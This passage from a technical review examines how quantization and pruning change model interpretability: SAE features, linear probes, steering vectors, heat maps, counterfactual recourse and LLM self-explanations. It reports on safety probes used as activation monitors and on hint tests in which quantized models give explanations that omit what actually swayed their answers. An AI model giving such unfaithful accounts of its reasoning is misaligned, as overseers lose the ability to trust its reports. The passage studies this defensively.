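| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% |
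| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% |

Almost every feature survived at 8 bits. At 6 bits, about half of Gemma's features had fallen below the threshold, but none was damaged. Duan calls such features blurred, meaning that they still tend to be active in the right places but no longer match the originals closely enough to be treated as the same features. Damage became common in Gemma only at 4 bits.

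The 7-bit row is the most striking, because perplexity improved while 18.7% of the features degraded. The improvement recurred in five random samples of the text. The model's outputs also differed from the original's more at 7 bits than at 8 and less than at 6, as expected if the rounding had worked correctly. Duan suggests that mild rounding may have acted as a kind of regularization, a disturbance that happens to make a model generalize better, but does not establish this.

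Duan could also predict from the original model alone which features would survive. The best single predictor was a feature's peak activation, the highest value it reached in the text. At 6 bits, 5% of the Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Duan's explanation is that rounding disturbs all features, but strong signals still stand out above the disturbance. Rare features were no more fragile than common ones once Duan controlled for their strength. A predictor combining four such statistics separated survivors from the rest with an AUC of 0.97 on Gemma and 0.92 on Pythia. Pruning damaged many of the same features.

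### How far to trust the sweep

Duan checked the measurement thoroughly. Comparing the original with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every feature, and different samples of text gave similar survival rates. But the survival rates depend heavily on the threshold. With Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive at a threshold of 0.80, 62% at 0.90 and 44% at 0.95. Nothing special happens at 0.9, so a result like "half the features survived" reflects Duan's choice of threshold. The decline from one bit-width to the next is more informative.

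Gemma's perplexity is a bigger problem. The original model scored 459 when Duan fed it text in blocks of 256 tokens, and 46 in a second test with up to 2,048 tokens of context. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) got 8.73 for the same model on the same collection of Wikipedia text, beginning every stretch of text with a special start token. A missing start token could explain Duan's high figures, though differences in text preparation may also have contributed.

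A model that predicts text this badly is not working normally, and rounding might improve its predictions by accident. The 7-bit result is therefore weak evidence that rounding can improve a model that works normally while degrading its features. The feature measurements came from the same setup as the perplexity of 459, so they may be affected too. Pythia showed a more modest version of the finding. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by only 2.3%, while 13.7% of its features degraded.

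Duan also simulated a crude form of quantization. All the weights feeding one output unit shared a single rounding step, whereas common 4-bit schemes use a separate step for each small group of weights, often 128. Many also use calibration text to adjust the rounding. GPTQ chooses rounded values that limit the error in each layer's output, and AWQ uses the model's activity on that text to identify and protect the most important weights. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, 4-bit AWQ raised the perplexity of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B by about 5%, while Duan's 4-bit rounding raised Gemma's by 46%. Duan's 4-bit result therefore probably overstates the damage in a typical 4-bit download.

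Finally, Duan did not test whether the changed features altered what the model did. A feature can drift without affecting any output, and the SAE was already an approximate tool. The results show that an SAE fitted to the original model may give different readings on a rounded copy, but not that the copy reaches its answers differently.

### Why two other studies found little change

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, studied individual neurons instead of SAE features and concluded that the effects were mostly minor. They used bitsandbytes to quantize six models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, to 8 and 4 bits, and compared the results with the 16-bit versions. One measure was the share of "dead" neurons, whose activity stays near zero on every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits,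 and the other models changed just as little.

Results varied more on another measure, the number of neurons that contributed strongly to the model's answers. The total for Mistral-7B hardly changed at 8 bits but fell from 1,487 to 1,113 at 4 bits, and in its first layer it fell from 513 to 142. In Qwen-3B the total rose slightly. Accuracy usually dropped by 1–4%, but the 8-bit version of Phi-2 lost 17% on judging the sentiment of film reviews.

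These results don't contradict Duan's, because Singh and Sajjad counted neurons without tracking each one. If one neuron becomes inactive and another becomes active, the count stays the same, but an explanation that relied on the first neuron no longer works. Similarly, finding that a concept layer uses 32 concepts in both the original and the copy wouldn't show that they are the same concepts.

*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that Google's SAEs for Gemma 3 still rebuilt the models' internal states well after quantization. It tested quantized copies with 4 billion and 12 billion weights. The share of the states left unexplained rose from 0.35% to 0.38% in the smaller model at 4 bits and from 0.42% to 0.44% in the larger one. Quantization had moved the states by more than the SAEs' usual reconstruction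 error, so the SAEs' stable performance wasn't just due to the states staying the same.

But an SAE can rebuild a shifted state just as accurately from a different set of features. The author acknowledges this and says that only a direct comparison of features would settle the question. Good reconstruction rules out the possibility that the SAE can no longer describe the copy's states, but it is compatible with Duan's finding that the description changes.

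### Probes and steering under quantizers in real use

A probe is the closest analogue to a known concept head because developers train both on labelled examples. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on instruction-tuned versions of two ordinary models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan then applied the frozen probes to quantized copies, including 8-bit and NF4 versions of both models and GPTQ and AWQ versions of Qwen.

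Across 840 combinations of probe, layer, training sample and quantized copy, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 16. It never fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan considered a probe unusable. The typical loss was 0.002 to 0.006 at every depth Duan tested. Other groups found similar results. Probes in *NeuroFilter* (2026), a system for protecting private data, were largely unaffected by the level of quantization. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a visible drop for Qwen2.5-3B under NF4, but mostly in one layer.

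These results are much more encouraging than the SAE results, partly because the quantizers were milder. A probe for a broad topic can also draw on many parts of the internal state, so its signal is strong, while many SAE features are weak. Finally, AUC is a less strict test because it measures only how texts are ranked, and many activations can change without changing that ranking.

This tolerance limits what we can learn from probes about top-32 selection. Suppose rounding raises the raw score of "import tariffs" by the same amount on every text. Its AUC doesn't change, because texts about tariffs still score higher than other texts. But the concept now ranks higher against the other 33,731 known concepts in each of them, so it enters explanations where it doesn't belong, and checking each concept's AUC separately would miss this.

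Steering experiments test the opposite use of a concept, adding its direction to the internal state to change the output. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, extracted vectors for sentiment and length of reasoning separately from the full-precision, 8-bit and NF4 versions of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The 8-bit vectors lay within about 9 degrees of the originals, and the NF4 vectors within about 19 degrees. Makarov tested whether vectors from the original model also work on a quantized copy. This is closer to Steerling's situation, because its concept embeddings come from the original's training. On NF4 copies, the original's steering reduced toxic language about as well as steering refitted to the copy.

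Broad directions largely survive quantization, even at 4 bits. But a steering vector is an average over many examples, and averaging removes much of the noise that would affect a concept's activation at a single token. The model's performance can also decline even if a direction survives. Without steering, Bhandari and Wade's NF4 version of Mistral-7B solved 36.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 54.5% for the original.

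Tests of what models know suggest that quantization damages weaker and rarer content first. Quantizing Qwen3-8B to 4 bits with AWQ raised its perplexity only slightly but lowered its score on recalling pairs from the prompt from 48% to 38%. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also rounded internal states to 4 bits, and found that a 6–16% rise in perplexity came with a 10–23% drop in correct answers to factual questions. Facts that none of their other models knew were lost six to eight times as often as facts that all the other models knew. Ranking the quantizers by perplexity gave almost the same order as ranking them by harm to these answers, so perplexity helps in choosing between two quantized copies, but it understates the harm.

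*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested GGUF copies of small models and found that they could still write rare words that they could no longer define. Five of the 4-bit copies showed a significant loss, all from models with at most 4 billion weights. The paper suggests that each blurred feature may remain usable by itself, but that a precise meaning fails sooner because it needs many features at once. Nobody has yet checked this explanation inside the models. If it is right, a concept list could look almost intact even though the copy has lost a distinction that depended on several weak concepts together.

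### What must be inferred for a concept layer

Most explanations would likely change very little in an 8-bit copy of Steerling. SAE features, probes and steering vectors all held up well at 8 bits, and Steerling is larger than most of the models in these tests. *Towards Green AI* (2026), a comparison of quantization methods, found that larger models tend to tolerate low precision better.

The evidence at 4 bits is mixed. Concepts with strong activations will probably remain recognizable, as the probes did. Weak concepts near the cut-off are more likely to swap, and their contributions could change without affecting the text. We can't tell from existing studies what share of explanations this would affect.

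Guide Labs trained the known head together with the rest of the model, which may have made its named concepts easier to detect than the features an SAE finds afterwards. The head's position may be a disadvantage, because the concept layer comes after the main body of the network, where errors from all the earlier layers have accumulated. In Duan's feature study, 99.95% of Pythia's features survived 6-bit rounding at layer 2, but only 62% did at layer 4. The two layers had different SAEs, so depth may not explain the whole difference. The probes showed no such decline.

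Duan excluded features active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens, a cutoff that would also exclude many of Steerling's named concepts. Steerling keeps 32 of 33,732 known concepts at each position, so the average concept is active at about 0.095% of positions. A similar test of Steerling would need far more text, or text chosen to contain the rarer concepts, to measure the survival rate of a typical concept.

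### Choosing what to round

Someone making a quantized copy has to decide how many bits to use, how to round, and which parts to leave alone. Using 8 bits halves the memory of a 16-bit model, and in *Towards Green AI* most 8-bit methods stayed within 2.5% of the original's accuracy. The 4-bit results depended much more on the method and the task, but a model may need 4 bits to fit on the available hardware. Even at 8 bits, *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that the decisions of two kinds of copy differed from the original's by more than a model's decisions vary between restarts.

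The rounding method can matter as much as the number of bits, and no one method is best for every model. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) compared three methods on the same models. GPTQ did the least damage overall, AWQ reduced Gemma3-27B's performance by about 20%, and plain 4-bit rounding badly degraded Qwen3-32B's performance. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* found a small but reliable difference in accuracy between two popular 4-bit formats, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M and Nvidia's NVFP4.

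*When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) explains that GPTQ and AWQ reduce rounding error by calibrating on a small set of sample texts. If those texts contain nothing about a concept in the concept layer, the method has little information about which weights that concept needs. A hospital using a medical model should therefore prefer a copy calibrated on medical text, although there seems to be no published test of how much this helps a concept layer.

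Some methods round the internal states as well as the weights, which is faster but riskier. If the largest number in a state is 70, the step at 4 bits is 70/7 = 10, and every number between -5 and 5 becomes zero. A concept that the head detects through several numbers of size 3 would lose its signal completely. Many methods first rotate the state, which mixes its numbers so that none is so extreme. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that without rotation, rounding to zero harmed recall from the prompt far more than random noise of the same size.

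*The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) tested selective precision on nine ordinary models by raising chosen layers to 8 bits, leaving the others at 4, and measuring how much of the lost performance returned. It argues that extra bits help more when spread across the whole model than concentrated in a few places. But that conclusion is about output quality, which damage to a concept head barely affects.

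Leaving the concept heads and embeddings at 16 bits is an obvious precaution, and it takes a modest amount of extra memory. Steerling has 8.4 billion weights, which take up about 4.2 GB at 4 bits. If its internal state has 4,096 numbers, a common size for such models, then keeping the embeddings of the known concepts at 16 bits adds about 0.2 GB. Keeping those of the unknown concepts at 16 bits as well raises the added memory to about 0.8 GB. At 8 bits, both sets would add less than 0.3 GB.

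This precaution removes a second source of error, which makes any remaining change in the explanation easier to trace to the model's internal state. It can't repair a state that rounding has changed. Duan's SAE features degraded even though Duan never rounded the SAE, the embeddings or the output matrix. A full-precision concept head would likewise receive a shifted state from the rounded network below it.

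Automatic tools may instead give the concept heads the fewest bits. Some tools choose the precision of each part of a model by measuring how much rounding that part hurts the model's predictions. In Steerling, the residual keeps errors in the concept heads from showing up in the output, so such a tool would find that rounding the heads has almost no effect on predictions. Anyone quantizing a concept-layer model should therefore set the precision of the heads by hand or include a measure of the concepts in the tool's objective.

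### Models trained at low precision

Developers can avoid some of these problems with quantization-aware training, which lets the weights adjust to the rounding. Google has released versions of Gemma 4 trained this way. *QUASAR* (2026) proposes an improved method for such training and lists GGUF releases of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models that have been through it.

For a concept-layer model, the result would depend on what the training rewards. If developers train only for good text, the weights before the concept layer may shift to compensate for the rounding, but nothing corrects the known head if the rounding has made it misread the state. To preserve the explanations, developers would have to keep the concept labels and the concept loss during this stage, and repeat the training on concept edits that made steering reliable. Someone with only the published weights usually doesn't have the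 labels needed.

When the official release is a 4-bit model, that model becomes the reference. Its developer should measure concept contribution and concept detection on it, because figures from a 16-bit version that nobody runs would apply to a different model. If the 16-bit version is unpublished, outsiders can't calculate an explanation match with it, but they can still edit a concept in the 4-bit model and check whether the score changes as the explanation predicts.

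## Quantization: what rounding does to the explanations users see

Users usually see an explanation as a heat map over an image, a score for each word of a prompt, a statement of what would have changed the decision, or a model-written paragraph explaining the answer. They rarely see the model's features or concept activations. Several groups have compared such explanations before and after quantization, but they almost always used post-hoc methods on ordinary models. Their results apply to built-in transparency only where it shares a mechanism with the post-hoc method tested.

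### How an explanation can change when the answer doesn't

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so rounding changes its answer only if it gives another class the highest score. Explanations depend on more than which class scores highest. Many use a gradient, which measures how fast a score changes as part of the input changes, and a small error in a score can mean a large error in its gradient. For example, suppose the original model computes the score s = x, and rounding makes the quantized copy compute s = x + 0.01·sin(100x). The two scores never differ by more than 0.01, but the gradient, which is 1 everywhere in the original, varies between 0 and 2 in the copy.

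Grad-CAM is a popular way of making heat maps for image classifiers. It starts with the many small maps in the classifier's last convolutional layer, each marking where some pattern occurs in the image. It uses the gradient of the class score to give each map a weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. If the weight of a map that marks the road under a bicycle changes from −0.05 to 0.05, the road can appear in the heat map while the label remains "bicycle".

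LIME does not use gradients. It alters random parts of the image, records the model's prediction each time, and fits a simple formula that gives each part a weight. The altered images do not look like normal photographs, so a quantized copy may respond to them differently from the original even if the two agree on unaltered images.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. It depends on how far the input lies from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. Rounding can shift this boundary slightly while changing few decisions on real inputs, since most lie well away from it.

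### Heat maps from five image classifiers

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, measured how much rounding changes heat maps. They trained five standard classifiers to tell pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles, then rounded the weights to 8 and 4 bits with a method that keeps each layer's output close to the original's. Accuracy fell only slightly. The table gives the average correlation between each rounded copy's heat maps and the original's.

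| | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

DenseNet161's explanations hardly changed, while EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps had little in common with the original model's even at 8 bits. The team also selected the most important 20% of pixels in each map and divided the area two selections shared by the total area they covered. For EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps at 8 bits, this ratio was 0.14, compared with about 0.11 for two random selections of the same size.

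Rabbi and colleagues attribute these differences to architecture, such as DenseNet's many connections between layers. The experiment included only one or two models of each design, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from everything else that differs between the five.

To check whether the new maps were wrong, the team blacked out the regions of each image in the map's order of importance and recorded how quickly the model's confidence fell. They then started from a blurred image and restored the regions in the same order. If the map has found the regions that matter, the gap between average confidence in the two runs should be large. For EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps, the gap was 0.156 in the original, 0.179 at 8 bits and 0.141 at 4 bits. The quantized models' maps were therefore about as faithful to those models as the original's maps were to the original, even though the correlation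 between the 4-bit maps and the original's was only 0.11. But the original's maps weren't very faithful to begin with, since the original VGG19 had a gap of 0.425.

VGG19 shows the reverse, with a better explanation match but a greater loss of faithfulness. At 4 bits, its LIME maps still had a correlation of 0.83 with the original's, but the gap had fallen to 0.336.

Rabbi and colleagues also looked at images that the original classified correctly and the copy got wrong. The copy's Grad-CAM maps for these images usually correlated negatively with the original's, with averages between −0.63 and −0.05 for the 8-bit models. The team concludes that the copy relied on different parts of the image. This is plausible, but some of the difference would arise anyway if each map explained the label its own model predicted. With only two classes, regions that count for pizza count against steak, and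 Grad-CAM discards regions that count against the class it explains.

### Where the damage enters

In the KAIST workshop paper *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, Chung, Kim and Choi (2025) tried to find out which layers cause the change. They rounded three image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, to 4 bits one layer at a time, starting from the input. After rounding each layer, they measured the error in the model's internal activity and compared its heat maps for 500 images with the original model's.

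The researchers found no relationship between the size of the error and the change in the heat maps, though they had expected the largest errors to cause the largest changes. In ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, the error grew most in the later layers, but rounding the early layers did the most harm to the heat maps. They therefore suggest keeping early layers at higher precision. Of the three methods they compared, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer, held up better than Grad-CAM or integrated gradients.

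Chung and colleagues always rounded the early layers first, when the heat maps were still intact and could degrade the most, which weakens their conclusion about those layers. Rounding only the late layers of a fresh copy would show whether this does less harm or only seemed to because it came last. The team also measured only similarity to the original, so their results concern explanation match.

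Researchers had tried to prevent such changes some years earlier. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) aims to preserve the heat map during pruning, distillation and quantization. *Generalizable Mixed-Precision Quantization via Attribution Rank Preservation* (2021) chooses the number of bits for each layer so that the pixels keep their order of importance. It doesn't try to preserve the exact importance values, because low-precision networks have less capacity and concentrate on fewer parts of the image. Forcing them to reproduce the whole map made their predictions worse.

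### Advice that stops working

People sometimes act on counterfactuals. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that paying off one loan would have led to approval, which is advice researchers call recourse. If the bank works out this advice on the original model but makes decisions with a quantized copy, the applicant may follow it and still be rejected.

Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *When Bits Break Recourse*, tested this on three standard datasets covering income, credit and reoffending. They computed the cheapest change that would win a favorable decision from the original, leaving fixed attributes such as age alone. They then measured how often that change failed on the copy and how much more the cheapest successful change cost there. On the income dataset, where the original was 85.8% accurate, they found:

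| Quantized copy | Accuracy | Advice that failed | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 85.6% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| 4 bits | 85.0% | 17.6% | 24.6% |
| Mixed precision | 85.4% | 12.1% | 16.2% |
| Mixed precision, calibrated on counterfactuals | 85.4% | 8.9% | 11.8% |
| The same, with bits assigned by effect on counterfactuals | 85.5% | 7.4% | 10.1% |
| Quantization-aware training on counterfactuals | 85.7% | 6.1% | 7.1% |

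Recourse is fragile because the smallest change that wins approval usually takes the applicant only just across the decision boundary. Yahyati and colleagues prove that if rounding alters every class score by at most ε, the favorable class still wins as long as it led by more than 2ε. Suppose "approve" scores 5.3 and "deny" scores 5.0 after the change, and rounding can move each score by 0.2. The lead of 0.3 is less than the required 0.4, so the quantized copy could score them at 5.1 and 5.2 and deny the applicant. In one mixed-precision copy, 71% of the advice on the income dataset met the condition and none of it failed, while 42% of the rest did.

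The two calibrated copies in the table needed no retraining. For each case in the calibration sample, the team used the original model to find the change that would reverse the decision, then added the changed case to the sample. The quantizer then kept each layer's output close to the original model's for both the unchanged and the changed cases. In the more effective version, the team also measured how strongly each layer affected the decision on the changed cases and gave more bits to the layers with the strongest effect. This took 29% longer than plain quantization.

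Under ordinary mixed precision, the advice failed more often for Black defendants (15.1%) than for white defendants (12.4%) on the reoffending dataset. Training on counterfactuals lowered these rates to 8.3% and 6.9%.

One alternative is to compute the advice on the copy that makes the decisions. On the income dataset, this advice succeeded for 92.5% of people, not 100%, because the search for the smallest change is approximate. When the team slightly varied the quantizer's settings, the same advice succeeded only 78.1% of the time. So advice computed on one publisher's 4-bit file may not hold for another's. These were small networks for tabular data, and the rates could be quite different in a large language model.

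### A model's written account of itself

A language model can explain its answer in prose, but nothing forces the explanation to describe how the model reached the answer. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied such explanations, mainly in four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights, and compared the originals with copies quantized with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes. The effect depended on the quantizer, the kind of explanation and the measure used, and in some settings the copies did better than the originals.

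The later version, *Through a Compressed Lens* (2026), covers only factual recall. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) expands the work on explanations and adds faithfulness tests, using six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

One of these tests adds a misleading hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. An explanation fails if the hint changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint. Another test, CC-SHAP, measures how much each input word influences the answer and how much it influences the explanation, then scores how similar the two patterns are, from −1 to 1. On average, quantization lowered the pass rate on the hint test by 3.4% and the CC-SHAP score by 0.05.

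The small average hides more change in individual cases. On the hint test, 8.5% of explanations went from faithful to unfaithful and 4.7% went the other way, so about one in eight changed status. Some copies also did far worse than the average. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B is the most instructive, especially alongside a result for the same model and quantizer from the 2025 study:

| | Original | 4-bit GPTQ copy |
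|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| Automatic score for errors in explanations (0 is best) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Explanations that passed the hint test | 90.0% | 41.8% |
| CC-SHAP | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Facts recalled, from the 2025 study | 73.1% | 25.2% |

On the sentence task, this copy was more accurate than the original, and its explanations looked just as good. But most of its explanations failed the hint test. A model that ignores the hint can't fail this test, so the copy may have become easier to mislead as well as worse at reporting the hint's influence. CC-SHAP didn't detect the problem, probably because it measures which words influenced the explanation without checking what the explanation claims about them. Testers who each used only one of these measures could therefore have reached opposite verdicts.

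Wang and colleagues also asked the models to identify which words mattered to an answer. The original Qwen2.5-7B did so faithfully in 36% of cases and its 4-bit bitsandbytes copy in 28%, while the AWQ copy matched the original. Larger models generally kept more of their faithfulness in all these tests, and the researchers recommend a large quantized model over a small unquantized one when faithfulness matters.

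### Does a better rating mean a more faithful explanation?

Both papers report the same study of human readers. Forty-eight native English speakers rated explanations from three sizes of Qwen2.5 for trustworthiness and coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanations were either written justifications or counterfactual examples, in which the model rewrites a sentence to change its own answer. Explanations from quantized copies usually scored lower than the original model's, but they scored higher in 5 of the 36 comparisons.

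These improvements could easily be chance. The largest was 0.21 points, while the largest fall was 1.69. Each participant rated 15 explanations, which works out to only about 30 ratings for each combination of model copy and explanation type.

Even a reliable improvement wouldn't show that explanations had become more faithful. The hint test and the ratings of written justifications used the same sentence task, so they can be compared directly:

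| | Trustworthiness | Coherence | Passed the hint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, original | 3.38 | 3.50 | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, AWQ | 2.92 | 3.71 | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 3.41 | 3.41 | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AWQ | 2.55 | 2.47 | 92.6% |

Readers found the explanations from the AWQ copy of the 72-billion-weight model more coherent but less trustworthy than the original's, while its pass rate stayed the same. For the 32-billion-weight model, both ratings dropped by almost a full point and the pass rate barely moved. The readers could not see the models' computation, so their ratings reflect only their impressions of the text. Wang and colleagues suggest that quantization may sometimes raise quality by narrowing the range of words a model chooses, which makes its language simpler and more consistent. Readers could prefer simpler language even if it described the computation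 no better.

Automatic ratings cannot replace human ones here. Three language models used as judges showed no statistically significant agreement with the readers. AWQ preserved explanation quality best overall by the automatic measures, yet readers gave its written justifications the lowest trust scores at two of the three model sizes. The two papers also disagree about the direction of the bias. The 2025 version concluded that automatic scores exaggerated the decline compared with human ratings. The 2026 paper uses the same human ratings but reports a larger decline in the human ratings (up to 8.5%) than in the automatic scores (up to 4.4%).

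### What carries over to trained attribution

Steerling computes its concept contributions while producing its output, without using a gradient, so small fluctuations in the score's gradient can't affect them. Rounding can still change which concepts are active.

Its input attribution does use gradients, but integrated gradients average the slope along a path, which removes much of the ripple. In the example above, the average slope between x = 0 and x = 1 is 1 in the original and about 0.995 in the copy, provided the program takes enough steps to follow the ripple. The word scores add up to the difference between the output scores for the full prompt and a fully masked one, so if quantization preserves those two output scores, it also preserves the total. It can still change how the total is divided among the words, and Chung and colleagues' results for integrated gradients on images suggest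 that this happens at 4 bits.

If early layers matter as much as Chung and colleagues believe, keeping Steerling's concept heads at 16 bits would do little to preserve its input attribution. The heads are near the output, and the gradient has to pass through every layer from there back to the prompt.

The problem with LIME's altered images should be smaller in Steerling, because it was trained on masked text. A tester can mask the words that the copy ranks highest and check whether its score falls more than when other words are masked. This test works only if the copy still treats a mask as missing information. Calibrating the quantizer only on unmasked text does not ensure that the copy keeps this ability, so it would make sense to include masked prompts in the calibration sample, as Yahyati and colleagues did with counterfactuals. Nobody appears to have tried this with masked prompts.

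Their safety condition also applies to concept edits. If a radiologist sets "bone spur" to zero and the original model's grade changes from severe to mild by a narrow margin, a quantized copy may keep the grade at severe. The explanation could still correctly predict the change in each score, but the edit would no longer change the grade.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) ran Steerling-8B on the same prompts with and without extra examples, converted each concept's contribution to a share of the total, and subtracted one set of shares from the other. The same method could easily compare the concept explanations of the original model and a quantized copy, but the total would have to include the residual. Otherwise, if every concept's contribution halved and the residual made up the difference, the concepts' shares would not change.

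The written attributions that Zhou and colleagues trained are closest to the self-explanations in these studies. Their method of withholding a suggestion and sampling new answers resembles the hint test, so a tester could repeat it on a quantized copy. The copy needs its own score, as the results for Qwen2.5-14B show.

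## Pruning, and models that are sparse by design

Pruned models and OpenAI's weight-sparse models both contain many zeros, but for different reasons. OpenAI's researchers imposed the zeros during training so that people could follow the remaining connections. Someone who prunes a finished model usually wants to save memory or time, and removes the weights that seem to matter least to the output, regardless of whether a person can read the connections that remain.

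### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value and removes the weights with the lowest scores. Wanda, a popular method that needs no retraining, also considers how active each weight's input is. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give both scores for the weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i:

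magnitude score = |W_ij|

Wanda score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j: the square root of the sum of its squared values over some calibration text. Wanda compares a weight only with the others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights. Suppose one output has four weights and half of them must go:

| Weight | Norm of its input | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
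|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −0.30 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| −0.02 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Magnitude pruning keeps 0.80 and −0.30. Wanda keeps 0.80 and 0.05, because the small weight has a very active input.

This difference could matter in a concept layer, where the last step of a concept head has one output per concept. If a single magnitude threshold applies to the whole model, a concept whose weights are all small could lose every one of them. Wanda would keep the same share of each concept's weights. But Wanda, like GPTQ and AWQ, depends on calibration text, and it may remove the weights that detect a rare concept if that concept never appears in the text. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility on a language model with a concept layer.

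### Which features survive pruning

The main evidence on pruning comes from ordinary models. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed 20% to 60% of the weights from three models with 1 to 2 billion weights each, without retraining them. They trained new SAEs on each original and each pruned copy, then compared the features' directions. A feature's direction is the list of numbers it adds to the rebuilt state. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned copy's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

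Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning. With 30% of the weights removed, 79% of Gemma 2 2B's features survived Wanda and 21% survived magnitude pruning. For Llama 3.2 1B with 50% of the weights removed, the figures were 71% and 51%, respectively.

Rare features also survived better than common ones. The table compares the fifth of features that were active least often with the fifth that were active most often:

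| Copy | Perplexity, original → copy | Rarest fifth survived | Commonest fifth survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda 30% | 410 → 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 30% | 64 → 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude 30% | 64 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features rely on weights that many other features share, so pruning is likely to remove some of those weights. A rare feature may depend on a few weights of its own.

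Only the first copy in the table is close to usable. The two Gemma 3 copies could barely predict text, so their survival rates are weak evidence about usable models. Perplexity was again a poor guide to feature survival, since the Wanda copy had the worse perplexity of the two but kept more features.

The advantage of rare features could also come partly from how the SAEs were trained. When the team trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starting points, only 1–4% of the features matched. The much higher match between originals and pruned copies probably depends on giving both SAEs the same starting point. Rare features get fewer updates during SAE training, so they may match better because they stay closer to that starting point. However, Duan used a single fixed SAE, which avoids this problem, and still found that features that were active more often were more likely to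 degrade under both pruning and rounding. This is mildly encouraging for concept layers, because most named concepts are rare.

Borobia and colleagues then tested whether the surviving features mattered more to the model's predictions. They took the 100 features with the best match and the 100 with the worst, switched them off one at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. In the original Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The gap was no more than 1.2% in any model, so the team concluded that survival does not predict causal importance.

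This test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. To switch off a feature, the team replaced the model's internal state with the SAE's reconstruction, which missed more than a third of the variation in the original models' states. If they compared the result with the untouched model, as their description suggests, most of the change came from that replacement rather than the missing feature. The study therefore gives no evidence that the surviving features matter more, but it doesn't establish that the two groups matter equally.

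A tester can read each concept's exact contribution to a score directly from a concept layer, without any such experiment. The tester can therefore report both how many concepts survived and what share of the original contributions survived. A copy that kept 95% of its concepts but lost the one that contributed most of the score for a diagnosis would have a high count but a low share.

### Pruning and rounding damage the same features

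To compare rounding with pruning, Duan rounded Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M to 6 bits, then pruned fresh copies by magnitude until their perplexity was about the same as the rounded models'. This required removing only 16% of Gemma's weights and 17.5% of Pythia's. In the table, a feature counts as failed if its correlation with the original was 0.9 or lower.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
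| Features that failed after 6-bit rounding | 48.7% | 37.6% |
| Features that failed after matched pruning | 61.4% | 39.0% |
| Overlap between the two groups | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Rank correlation of the damage | 0.98 | 0.98 |

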